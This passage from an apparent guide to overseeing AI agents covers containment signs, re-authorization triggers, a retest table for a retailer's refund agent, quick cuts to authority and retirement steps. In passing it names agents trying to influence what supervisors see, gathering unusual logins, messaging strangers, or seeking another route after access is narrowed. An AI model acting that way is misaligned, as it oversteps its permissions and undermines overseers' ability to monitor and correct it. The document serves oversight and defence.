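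The playbook also lists signs that call for immediate containment, such as an agent accumulating unusual data or logins, or trying to influence what its supervisors see. Near-misses belong in the record too. If the email tool blocks a message to a stranger, the customer is unharmed, but the agent has attempted something the council thought unlikely.

### When the council has to look again

The playbook requires re-authorization when an agent's scope, tools, authority or setting changes, and after an incident, a drift in behaviour or a change of risk tier. It also requires scheduled reviews. Kovrr prefers triggers to dates because nobody remembers the context after 90 days. But a trigger works only if somebody notices the change, so the retailer's 90-day expiry is still useful.

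Repeating every test after every change would take a lot of work, and teams would soon find reasons not to report changes. Qin and colleagues suggest four questions that help narrow the retesting: can the rest of the system still use the new version, do existing policies still constrain it, does it behave differently, and can staff still stop it and return to the previous version? The fourth is easy to forget, and in their simulation rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases where a version went wrong after activation.

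For the refund agent, the council could agree on a list like this in advance:

| Change | Tests to repeat | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model | All tests of refund decisions, handovers and attacks, on some unseen cases, and a comparison of the AI grader with people | Any behaviour may have changed |
| New instructions or tool description | The cases it concerns, plus a random sample of the rest | Small changes in wording can have wide effects |
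| New tool | The permission table, attacks through the new tool, simulated faults, and revoking access | The tool may complete a dangerous combination |
| Higher limit or wider access | The coded limits, attacks that aim at the new permission, and accuracy on the cases it covers | Old mistakes may now cost more |
| Lower limit or narrower access | Ordinary cases that used the old permission | The agent may fail, or look for another route |
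| New type of claim | Accuracy on that type, with the clerks' score as a baseline | The old results do not cover it |

Changing the model is unlikely to affect payment limits enforced in code, but engineers can rerun the tests of those limits anyway, since they take seconds. The graded cases take longer, so the team can begin with a small set and stop early if the new version is clearly worse.

The rules should not delay cuts to an agent's authority. If clerks find a run of wrong refunds on a Saturday, the operations owner should be able to lower the cap or pause the agent at once and tell the council on Monday. Restoring the old cap should require evidence and a signature.

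Retiring an agent also needs a procedure. The playbook asks organisations to revoke the agent's authority, remove its logins, and hand its tasks to a person or another system. If the retailer replaced the refund agent but forgot to hand over its open cases, customers could wait for replies that no one was assigned to send.
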